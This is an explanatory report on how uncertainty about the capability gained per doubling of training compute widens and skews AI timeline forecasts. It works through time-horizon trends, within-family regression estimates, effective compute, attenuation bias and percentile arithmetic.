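# How uncertainty about capability gained per compute doubling affects AI timeline forecasts

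## How does a compute trend become a date?

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as finishing a month-long software project without help. Many start from computing power, or "compute", because it has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate and models tend to become more capable when trained with more of it. The forecaster estimates how much ability each doubling of compute brings, then uses the growth rate of compute to work out the year in which AI will reach the stated level. Ability per doubling is much harder to measure than compute growth. Because the forecaster divides by it, uncertainty about its value widens the range of plausible dates, more on the late side than on the early side.

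### Compute and the time horizon

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives slightly slower growth for a broader set of "notable" models, at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling time of roughly six months.

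Capability needs a scale too. One widely used scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times per task and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

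probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the curve crosses 50% where t equals h, the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, or about 7 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

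Despite its name, the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. METR, the evaluator behind the measure, warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the current set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

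### The wait in two forms

Write D for the compute doubling time and r for the return per compute doubling, meaning the number of capability doublings gained when compute doubles. If r is 0.5, compute has to double twice for the time horizon to double once. The capability doubling time T follows directly:

T = D / r

A milestone lies some number of capability doublings beyond the best current model. Call that number the gap, G. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, means multiplying by about 10.4, and that is 3.4 doublings. If the rates stay constant, the wait W is the gap times the doubling time:

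W = G × D / r

The same formula looks different with a growth rate in it. Let g be the number of compute doublings per year, which is 1/D when D is in years. Then

W = G / (g × r)

In this form, the pace of compute growth and the return on compute are both in the denominator. Halving either one doubles the wait, and halving both quadruples it. An error in G only changes the wait proportionally, so a gap 10% too large gives a wait 10% too long.

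The gap G depends partly on how the milestone is defined. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore keeps the same doubling time T but adds 2 to 2.6 doublings to G. At 7 months per doubling, this delays the milestone by 14 to 18 months. METR (2026) also points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways and need more labour each time.

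### Two returns and two kinds of compute

As compute has grown, developers have also found better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given capability takes less compute every year. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. Researchers often combine it with compute growth in a single measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the idea with parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute. A better method shifts the whole line sideways, so a developer whose methods are four times as efficient reaches the capability that would have taken four times the compute with the old methods.

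Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into an equation. Suppose the time horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and an efficiency multiplier A. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

capability growth = fixed-algorithm return × (compute growth + algorithmic progress)

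with every growth rate in doublings per year. The fixed-algorithm return is r measured while training methods stay the same. It answers the question of how much longer the horizon would be if a developer ran the same recipe with twice the compute.

The trend return is cruder. It is past capability growth divided by past compute growth, and everything that improved while compute was growing ends up inside it, better algorithms included. Dividing the equation above by compute growth shows how the two are related:

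trend return = fixed-algorithm return × (1 + algorithmic progress / compute growth)

So the fixed-algorithm return belongs with effective compute, and the trend return belongs with plain training compute.

This illustration uses rounded values from Whitfill and colleagues, but the calculation is not one of their results. It assumes that compute doubles every 6 months. They estimate the fixed-algorithm return at 0.454, using families of models that share a training recipe. At that return, one doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Compute alone would therefore double the horizon every 6 / 0.454 = 13.2 months.

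The observed doubling time is about 7 months, or 1.71 doublings a year, and the difference is algorithmic progress. Dividing 1.71 by 0.454 gives 3.78 doublings of effective compute a year. Compute supplies 2 of them and algorithms the other 1.78, which is a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency each year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from the unrounded data, but they used the same equation, so the agreement is not an independent check. The trend return in this example is 1.71 / 2, or 0.86.

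| Return | Compute series | Horizon doubles every | Wait from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-algorithm, 0.454 | Effective, 3.78 doublings a year | 7 months | 24 months |
| Trend, 0.86 | Training, 2 doublings a year | 7 months | 24 months |
| Fixed-algorithm, 0.454 | Training, 2 doublings a year | 13.2 months | 45 months |
| Trend, 0.86 | Effective, 3.78 doublings a year | 3.7 months | 12.5 months |

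Pairing the fixed-algorithm return with plain training compute omits algorithmic progress and makes the wait nearly twice as long as it should be. Pairing the trend return with effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice, once in the return and once in the compute series, and shortens the wait by nearly half. These mistakes are easy to miss because neither answer looks absurd. Both put the wait off by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of algorithmic progress to compute growth, with each measured in doublings per year. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute doubles twice a year, the wait would be off by a factor of 1.5 at the low end of that interval and 3.8 at the high end.

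Forecasts use both physical and effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* distinguishes "physical FLOP" from "effective FLOP". According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's forecast converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute, so it projected effective compute.

The same error can occur on a smaller scale with the plain series. A 7-month horizon doubling time gives a trend return of 0.86 if compute doubles every 6 months, and 0.74 if it doubles every 5.2 months, as Epoch AI estimates. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's total research compute, which includes experiments as well as training runs, and find that it grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, which puts the return close to 1. Each return reproduces the 7-month horizon doubling time when the forecaster applies it to the compute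 series it came from. A forecaster who combines the 0.86 return with the 5.2-month compute doubling time gets a horizon doubling time of 6.1 months instead, purely because the data are mismatched.

### How far the two correct pairings agree

The two correct pairings give the same date only while compute growth and algorithmic progress keep their past proportion. Projecting with the trend return assumes that they will. Whitfill and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that researchers need compute for experiments, so over time algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. On that view, halving compute growth halves capability growth. They deliberately exclude from their model a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing the research speed up algorithmic progress without matching growth in compute. A forecaster who takes that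 possibility seriously has to use the fixed-algorithm return and project algorithmic progress separately. The choice between the two pairings starts to matter once compute growth departs from its trend.

Compute and algorithms are also harder to separate than the equation suggests, because the efficiency gain from a new method can grow with the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. This means the lines on Epoch AI's graph are not always parallel. In their reconstruction, two such scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels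 of compute.

If that is right, part of what the equation counts as algorithmic progress would not have happened without more compute, and the measured rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. That would favour the trend return. However, Epoch AI notes that none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, five orders of magnitude higher.

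### Scales without doublings

T = D / r works only for capability measures that can double, and many cannot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures by how they respond to compute. A percentage score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) cannot exceed 100, so the gain per compute doubling shrinks towards zero as models approach that ceiling, and there is no constant r. The time horizon behaves like a power law, in which every doubling of compute multiplies it by the same factor, so the formula fits it. A third kind of measure rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute.

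The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is of this third kind. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method assigns each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, all chosen together so that the predicted scores match the real ones. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point step is supposed to mean the same anywhere on the scale, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 300 would not mean twice GPT-5's capability. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

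A forecaster can use W = G / (g × r) unchanged by measuring the gap in points and the return in points per compute doubling. Comparing the result with a time-horizon forecast requires converting points to horizon doublings. Epoch AI's rough conversion, from when it launched the index, is 5 points to about one doubling. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This differs from the 7-month figure mostly because the two cover different periods. Kwa and colleagues also found a faster pace, one doubling every 143 days, among models from 2024.

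Converting index points into horizon doublings introduces an error of about a tenth, before any uncertainty about compute. Ho and colleagues fitted horizons to their raw capability scores and found that the horizon doubles every 0.19 raw units. In their table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 raw units apart. The two models are 20 points apart on the index, so one doubling is about 4.5 points. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months.

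### Reading a range of dates

Because G, D and r are all estimates, a forecast should give a probability distribution over dates. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance is 10% and 90%.

Forecasters can conveniently measure uncertainty in quantities they multiply and divide by using the log standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm. Small values are roughly proportional errors, so 0.1 means about 10% either way. Kwa and colleagues give an interval of 166 to 240 days for the horizon's doubling time, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.09 if the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The proportional reading is less accurate for larger values. A log standard deviation of 0.7 means a factor of two in either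 direction, and doubling a wait adds twice as many months as halving it removes.

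## How well is the capability gained per compute doubling known?

Two studies have measured fairly directly how much capability a compute doubling adds when algorithms are held fixed. On a common scale, their estimates range from 0.44 to 0.74 horizon doublings per compute doubling. All else equal, using the lowest estimate instead of the highest makes the forecast wait two-thirds longer. There are good reasons to think the true uncertainty is wider than this range.

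### Slopes within model families

A slope fitted to all available models would also include gains from better algorithms. Both studies therefore compare models within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each of their 30 data points pairs a model's training compute with its time horizon, which they often inferred from a benchmark score. They fitted

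log(time horizon) = constant + r × log(training compute)

with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, but the same slope r for all of them. The constants absorb differences in level, for example if one family has better training data throughout. Only the way the horizon changes with compute inside each group affects the slope.

The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after the constants (R² = 0.906), over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the points flattened somewhat at the top of that range. One possible reason is that Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. Past a certain size, adding parameters without adding data is a poor use of compute, and the models in METR's trend have probably kept parameters and data in steadier proportion. Whitfill and colleagues therefore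 replaced each model's compute with a standard formula's estimate of the least compute needed to reach the same training loss (the model's error in predicting text). This raised the R² to 0.949. The return of 0.454 comes from this adjusted fit, although a curve in which the return declines with compute fits slightly better.

Ho and colleagues fitted a similar line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

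The estimates use the equation capability = k ln(compute) + b, where capability is the raw score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and a higher b means better algorithms. There was enough data for three generations of Meta's models, with four models in each. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1.

To compare these slopes with 0.454, a forecaster can use the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between raw capability and the time horizon:

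time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Substituting the first equation into the second and taking logarithms gives

log(time horizon) = 3.69 × k × log(compute) + constant

so r is 3.69 × k. The three families then have returns of about 0.66, 0.74 and 0.44. They did not publish these converted figures, which serve here as an illustration.

The LLaMA 3.1 figure is very close to 0.454, but both studies used that family, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Ho and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis but give it a k of 0.15 in an appendix, which converts to a return of 0.55. Their method therefore gives an average of 0.50 for the two families behind the 0.454 estimate, about 10% higher. Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from the two older families.

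Across the three LLaMA families, the log standard deviation of the return is about 0.27, or roughly 30% either way. Three values are too few to estimate this spread precisely. If the log of the return is normally distributed across families, the 95% interval for the true log standard deviation runs from 0.14 to 1.7.

### Slopes across all models

Ho and colleagues also ran the regression on every model with a compute estimate, ignoring families. This gave a k of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), which corresponds to a return of about 0.81. They warn that this return is too high for a fixed-algorithm return, for the reason given above. It is close to the trend return of 0.86 from the earlier example.

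Adding each model's release date to the regression lowers k to about 0.12 and cuts the return by more than 40%, to about 0.46. These estimates are worked back from the paper's rounded figures. Compute has risen so closely with release date that their effects can barely be separated in the data, which is why the main analysis relies on model families.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, still uses the all-models approach. Its regression of the Epoch Capabilities Index on log compute across models gives about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. That equals 0.9 to 1.0 horizon doublings, depending on whether one horizon doubling is worth 5 points or 4.5.

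This estimate is probably too high for Cunningham and colleagues' purpose. They want to know how much a better algorithm raises capability when compute stays fixed, and because they work with effective compute, they need the return to compute with the algorithm held fixed. The average within-family slope from Ho and colleagues puts that return at about 4 index points per natural-log unit of compute. Cunningham and colleagues' main result is a calculation that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra index point raised research productivity by 15%. With a return of 4, that threshold would be 25%. They regard this return as the best-measured term in their condition for self-sustaining progress.

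| Estimate | Models compared | Horizon doublings per compute doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within families | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues | LLaMA family | 0.66 |
| Ho and colleagues | LLaMA 2 family | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.44 |
| Ho and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 family | 0.55 |
| Ho and colleagues | All models, with release date | 0.46 |
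| Ho and colleagues | All models, without release date | 0.81 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All models, without release date | 0.9 to 1.0 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates what share of past capability growth came from software. It reuses the two original studies and adds no new measurement, but it gives a sense of their precision. The results of Whitfill and colleagues imply a software share of 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%, and those of Ho and colleagues imply 52%. Compute accounts for the rest, and the fixed-algorithm return is the trend return multiplied by compute's share. If the trend return stays fixed, software shares of 31% to 71% correspond to fixed-algorithm returns from 0.58 down to 0.25, a log standard deviation of about 0.22.

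### What could be wrong with the within-family slopes

All of the families are open-weight, because researchers can calculate a model's training compute when they know its size and the amount of training data. The newest, Qwen 2.5, dates from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scaling laws for that kind of training remain largely unpublished. Doubling reinforcement-learning compute may improve capability by quite a different amount than doubling the compute that went into Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about generalizing from two families.

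Many of the horizons are also indirect. Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR normally does, so they recommend giving those measurements less weight. For the rest, they imputed horizons from benchmark scores. The conversion from Ho and colleagues predicts METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, but its coefficient of 3.69 multiplies every slope. If the coefficient is 20% too high, so are all the converted returns, and the error would not show up in the spread between families. The conversion was also fitted to models from many developers, and it may not hold within a single family.

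Measuring capability more directly would help, but time horizons are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR reported that confidence intervals for individual models' time horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions. It also found that the task lengths are noisy, with about 80% of individual human attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, which would inflate the best models' horizons. One correction method lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

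Random errors in the measured horizons only make the slope noisier, but overestimates that grow with capability make it too steep. Suppose a model family spans a tenfold range of compute, or 3.3 doublings, and the largest model's true horizon is 30% below the measured one. The error adds half a doubling to that model's measured horizon, so a slope drawn between the smallest and largest models is 0.15 too high. This should hardly affect the existing estimates, because the Llama and Qwen models have much shorter horizons than today's leading models. It would affect a new regression on the leading models.

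The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted their capability scores 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The estimated yearly growth in capability ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units, about 20% either side of the median, and k could plausibly vary by a similar amount. They also found signs of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The return may therefore differ between coding and understanding images, in which case a slope estimated from a broad mix of benchmarks need not apply to a milestone in software engineering.

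Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, makes the slope too shallow. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, so it looks too capable for its own training compute. Synthetic training data from a larger model has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues excluded Qwen 2.5 as distilled, but Whitfill and colleagues considered distillation in it minimal. Ho and colleagues have no explanation for the low LLaMA 3.1 slope and trust it less than the other two. Distillation would be a natural explanation, but as far as they know, Meta did not distil the smaller models in that family. The 0.454 estimate depends heavily on the LLaMA 3.1 family.

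### Noise in the compute estimates

Errors in compute have a more predictable effect than errors in capability. Let x be the true logarithm of a model's compute and y the logarithm of its horizon, with y = a + r × x. The researcher does not know x, only x + u, where u is an estimation error unrelated to x. The fitted slope is the covariance between observed compute and the horizon, divided by the variance of observed compute. The error adds nothing to the covariance on average, but it does add to the variance. In a large sample this gives

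fitted slope = r × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

The fraction is always below one, so noise pulls the slope towards zero, an effect called attenuation bias. An error that multiplies every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the slope, because it only shifts the line sideways.

How much the noise matters depends on the range of compute in the data. Take four models evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

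| Typical error in compute | Tenfold range of compute | Hundredfold range of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation of 0.3 (about 30%) | Slope 11% too low | Slope 3% too low |
| Log standard deviation of 0.7 (a factor of two) | Slope 40% too low | Slope 14% too low |

The bias is probably small for open-weight model families, because their developers publish model and dataset sizes. It would be serious in a regression on recent leading models, which cover a narrow range of compute and whose developers rarely say how much they used. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and ask companies to publish it. Companies have mostly disclosed other kinds of data. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Totals for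 research compute do not help much either, because final training runs are a small part of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Attenuation may also explain part of the gap between the two all-models regressions. Controlling for release date means that the slope depends only on compute differences between models of similar age. These differences are much smaller than the overall range, but the errors in the compute estimates are just as large. The return of 0.46 may therefore be too low, although 0.81 is too high.

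### Predicting a family nobody has measured

Forecasters need to predict the return for future leading models, and the sampling error within existing model families is a poor guide to how wrong that prediction could be. Models in the same family share a developer, a dataset and a training recipe, so anything unusual about the recipe affects all of them. If the thirty data points were independent, an R² of 0.949 would put the standard error of the slope at about 5% of its value. Whitfill and colleagues allow for the dependence by clustering their standard errors, which is partly why the range their results imply for the return is much wider than 5%.

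A simple model separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true log return between families, s the sampling error in one family's measured log return, and m the number of families. If a forecaster predicts the log return of a new family from the average of the old ones, the variance of the error is

τ² + (τ² + s²) / m

Testing more models or benchmarks in each family reduces s, and studying more families shrinks the whole second term. Neither changes the first τ², which is there because the new family will differ from the average.

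The three LLaMA families have a geometric mean return of 0.60. With a τ of 0.27, and ignoring s, the log standard deviation of the prediction for a fourth family is 0.31, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 1.1. This interval assumes that τ is exactly 0.27. Because τ was estimated from only three families, the standard correction is to use a t-distribution, which widens the interval to between 0.16 and 2.3.

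The wider interval probably overstates the uncertainty, since some of the 0.27 is sampling noise and the Qwen slope falls inside the range of the others. But both intervals assume that the next leading model is a random draw from the same population as Meta's 2023 and 2024 families, which is generous given how much training has changed since then.

### When better algorithms change the return

So far this report has treated r as a fixed number that researchers measure with error, but r might also change as algorithms improve. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism, taken from work by Sinha and colleagues, that helps show how. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The 50% horizon is the value of n at which this probability equals one half, which is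 roughly 0.69 / ε steps. A model with a 1% error rate per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that.

If the error rate falls with compute as a power law, ε ∝ C^(−α), then the horizon grows as C^α, and each doubling of compute yields α doublings of the horizon. The return per compute doubling, r, is therefore α. An algorithm that cuts errors by the same proportion at every scale lengthens the horizon without changing r, while one that makes errors fall more steeply with compute raises r.

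Such changes have happened. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, suggest that the two designs have different exponents. Let C be the compute that goes into the old design. The new one then reaches the same performance with less compute, by a factor proportional to

C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

If the old method's scaling exponent were two-thirds of the new one's, the efficiency gain from switching would grow as the cube root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would make the gain ten times larger. In one reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, the switch to an early form of the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute. Better balancing of model size against data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributes a further factor of 3.7. All the gains that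 don't depend on scale contribute only a factor of 2.6 together.

These experiments measured the loss, and the loss exponent cannot be used in place of r. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, about a fifth of 0.454. If the step-by-step mechanism is right, the error rate per step must fall much faster than the loss.

When gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the choice of comparison algorithm can determine whether there appears to be any progress. One example is a series of Transformers with growing compute that all use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Tadepalli lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains that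 range from about 9%, when only the scale-independent part counts, to more than threefold. If a forecaster attributes less of past progress to algorithms, they attribute more of it to compute, which raises the estimated capability gain per compute doubling.

Still, this may be less of a problem for recent models than the Transformer example suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer, the exponent hardly changed. All the families behind the estimates of 0.44 to 0.74 are Transformers, so treating r as roughly constant is defensible for the period they cover. However, the experiments did not include reinforcement learning or anything else from after 2023, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether newer algorithms change k.

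Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what is at stake with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) × C

where A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. While A is smaller than C, capability equals A × C, and doubling compute doubles it. When A is larger, developers have algorithms that they lack the compute to exploit. Capability is then C², and doubling compute quadruples it. The return is 1 in one regime and 2 in the other, even though nothing about the formula has changed. In the second regime, better algorithms bring no gain at all until compute catches up.

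They also offer a reason for doubting that algorithms must work this way. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up and had a strong incentive to look for them. With limited compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past data cannot show which explanation is right, because leading developers' compute grew throughout the period they cover.

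## How does an error in the return widen and skew the projected date?

The wait until a milestone, W = G × D / r, gets shorter as the return r gets larger. If a forecaster knows the gap G and the compute doubling time D exactly, each value of r gives one date, and lower returns give later dates. Someone who sees a 10% chance that r is below 0.6 must therefore see a 10% chance that the wait is longer than G × D / 0.6. The 10th percentile of r gives the 90th percentile of W, and for any percentile q,

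qth percentile of W = G × D / ((100 − q)th percentile of r)

If the return r is the only uncertain term, the median r gives the median wait, whatever the shape of r's distribution. A wider range for r with the same median therefore spreads out the projected dates without moving the median date.

The dates do not spread evenly, though. In the earlier example, compute doubles every 6 months, the trend return is 0.86, and the time horizon has to grow from 16 to 167 hours. The table varies the return by equal steps above and below 0.86.

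| True return | Wait (months) | Change from central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 44.1 | 20.5 later |
| 0.66 | 30.8 | 7.2 later |
| 0.86 | 23.6 | none |
| 1.06 | 19.2 | 4.5 earlier |
| 1.26 | 16.1 | 7.5 earlier |

If a forecast overestimates the return r by 0.2, the milestone arrives 7 months later than projected, but an underestimate of 0.2 brings it forward by only 4.5 months. With errors of 0.4, the delay is nearly three times as long as the advance. The delays are longer because a small change in r moves the wait by G × D / r² per unit of r, which grows quickly as r falls.

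The same thing happens with a measured trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly gain is the product of compute growth and the trend return, so a forecaster can divide a capability gap by it to get the years needed to close the gap. A gap of 1.65 units, about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, takes 3.0 years at the central rate, 2.5 years at the fast end and 3.7 at the slow end. The interval for the rate extends slightly further above the central estimate (0.12) than below it (0.10), but the interval for the date extends further on the late side (0.67 years) than on the early side (0.54 years).

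The same uncertainty about the rate skews the forecast towards late dates when the forecaster fixes the capability, and towards high capability when the forecaster fixes the date. For example, a forecaster who asks how much capability AI will gain in three years multiplies by the rate and gets 1.35 to 2.01 units, a range that extends slightly further above the central estimate of 1.65 than below it.

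### Adding up independent errors

In practice G and D are uncertain too. Taking logarithms turns the formula for the wait into a sum:

ln W = ln G + ln D − ln r

If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(ln W) = Var(ln G) + Var(ln D) + Var(ln r)

Dividing by an uncertain number adds as much variance on the log scale as multiplying by it. Division becomes subtraction on that scale, but variance depends on squared deviations, so the minus sign has no effect. Correlated errors add covariance terms, which can make the total variance larger or smaller.

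Consider an illustrative forecast with a median wait of 5 years and a known gap. Let the log standard deviation be 0.27 for r, the spread between the three LLaMA families, and 0.12 for D. The 0.12 is an assumption, though a reasonable one given that the two compute doubling times quoted earlier, 5.2 months and about 6 months, differ by roughly that much. The variance of ln W is

0.27² + 0.12² = 0.0729 + 0.0144 = 0.0873

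The log standard deviation of the wait is the square root of this, about 0.30. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, a factor of 1.46. That puts the milestone between 3.4 and 7.3 years from now, with 80% probability. Uncertainty about the return accounts for about five-sixths of the variance.

A forecaster who skips this step and combines the pessimistic 10th percentile of r with the pessimistic 90th percentile of D gets a wait of 8.2 years. That is roughly the 95th percentile, not the 90th, because r and D are unlikely to both be that bad at once.

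Because the errors add as squares, the largest one dominates, and better information about the smaller one hardly helps:

| Improvement | Log standard deviation of W | 80% range (years) | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.4 to 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Forecaster learns D exactly | 0.27 | 3.5 to 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Forecaster halves the error in r | 0.18 | 4.0 to 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecaster learns r exactly | 0.12 | 4.3 to 5.8 | 1.5 |

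The variance budget depends heavily on the 0.27 figure, which is poorly known. If it were 0.14, the low end of its 95% interval, r would still account for 58% of the variance. If it were 0.5, which is well inside the interval, r would account for 95%, and the 80% range would run from 2.6 to 9.7 years.

The 0.27 figure is for returns with fixed algorithms, so the D in the sum should be the doubling time of effective compute, and 12% is a low estimate of the error in that series. However, forecasters often infer algorithmic progress from the same capability trend and the same r, so the errors in D and r are not independent.

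### Why the mean date is later than the median

Forecasters usually report medians, but a mean is the natural quantity for anyone averaging costs or benefits over possible dates. They can calculate the median wait from the median return, but they can't calculate the mean wait from the mean return alone.

To see by how much it differs, write r as μ × (1 + e), where μ is the mean return and e is the proportional error, which averages zero. Then

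1/r = (1/μ) × (1 − e + e² − e³ + …)

Taking the average removes the e term. The average of e² is the square of the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of r divided by its mean. Dropping the higher terms leaves

E[1/r] ≈ (1 + CV²) / μ

where E[…] means the average. This is the delta method, a standard way of approximating the average of a function of an uncertain quantity, taken to second order. Stopping at first order would give 1/μ and miss the effect completely.

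If the errors in r are symmetric, the mean return is also the median return, so G × D / μ is the median wait and the mean wait is longer by a fraction CV². With a CV of 0.27, that is 7%, or about 4 months on a median of 5 years. If the logarithm of r follows a bell curve instead, the mean return is above the median return, and the mean wait exceeds the median by only about half as much. In both cases the mean wait is longer because late dates lie further from the median than equally likely early ones. The mean wait can be shorter than the median only if r has a long enough upper tail.

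The three LLaMA families show the effect on a small scale. Their returns of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.44 mean that each horizon doubling takes 1.52, 1.35 and 2.27 compute doublings, an average of 1.71. Averaging the returns before inverting gives 1.63, about 5% too low. The delta method predicts a 4% shortfall.

For a CV of 0.27, the correction is small compared with the width of the range, but the approximation becomes unreliable when low values of r are plausible. Suppose r is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b. The exact average of 1/r is then ln(b/a) / (b − a), which can be compared directly with the approximation. All three ranges below are centred on 0.5.

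| Range of r | Exact excess of mean wait over median | Delta-method estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 134% | 32% |

The dropped terms, e³ and beyond, are negligible when errors are small compared with the mean. As r approaches zero, e approaches −1, successive terms barely shrink, and the approximation misses most of the delay. If r can come arbitrarily close to zero, the mean wait may not exist. The percentile formula avoids these problems because it is exact.

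### Errors in slope and errors in level

An error in r changes the slope of the capability trend. Forecasters can also misjudge the trend's current level, the capability of today's best model, which puts an error in G. Kwa and colleagues compare the two errors by extrapolating from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon of 167 hours is about 8 doublings away, so at a doubling time of 218 days it arrives 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would delay the milestone by another 4.8 years, while a true horizon for o1 of half the measured one would delay it by only 0.6 years.

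In terms of the capability doubling time T, the two delays are

delay from a level error = T × (error in doublings)

delay from a slope error = G × T × (proportional error in T)

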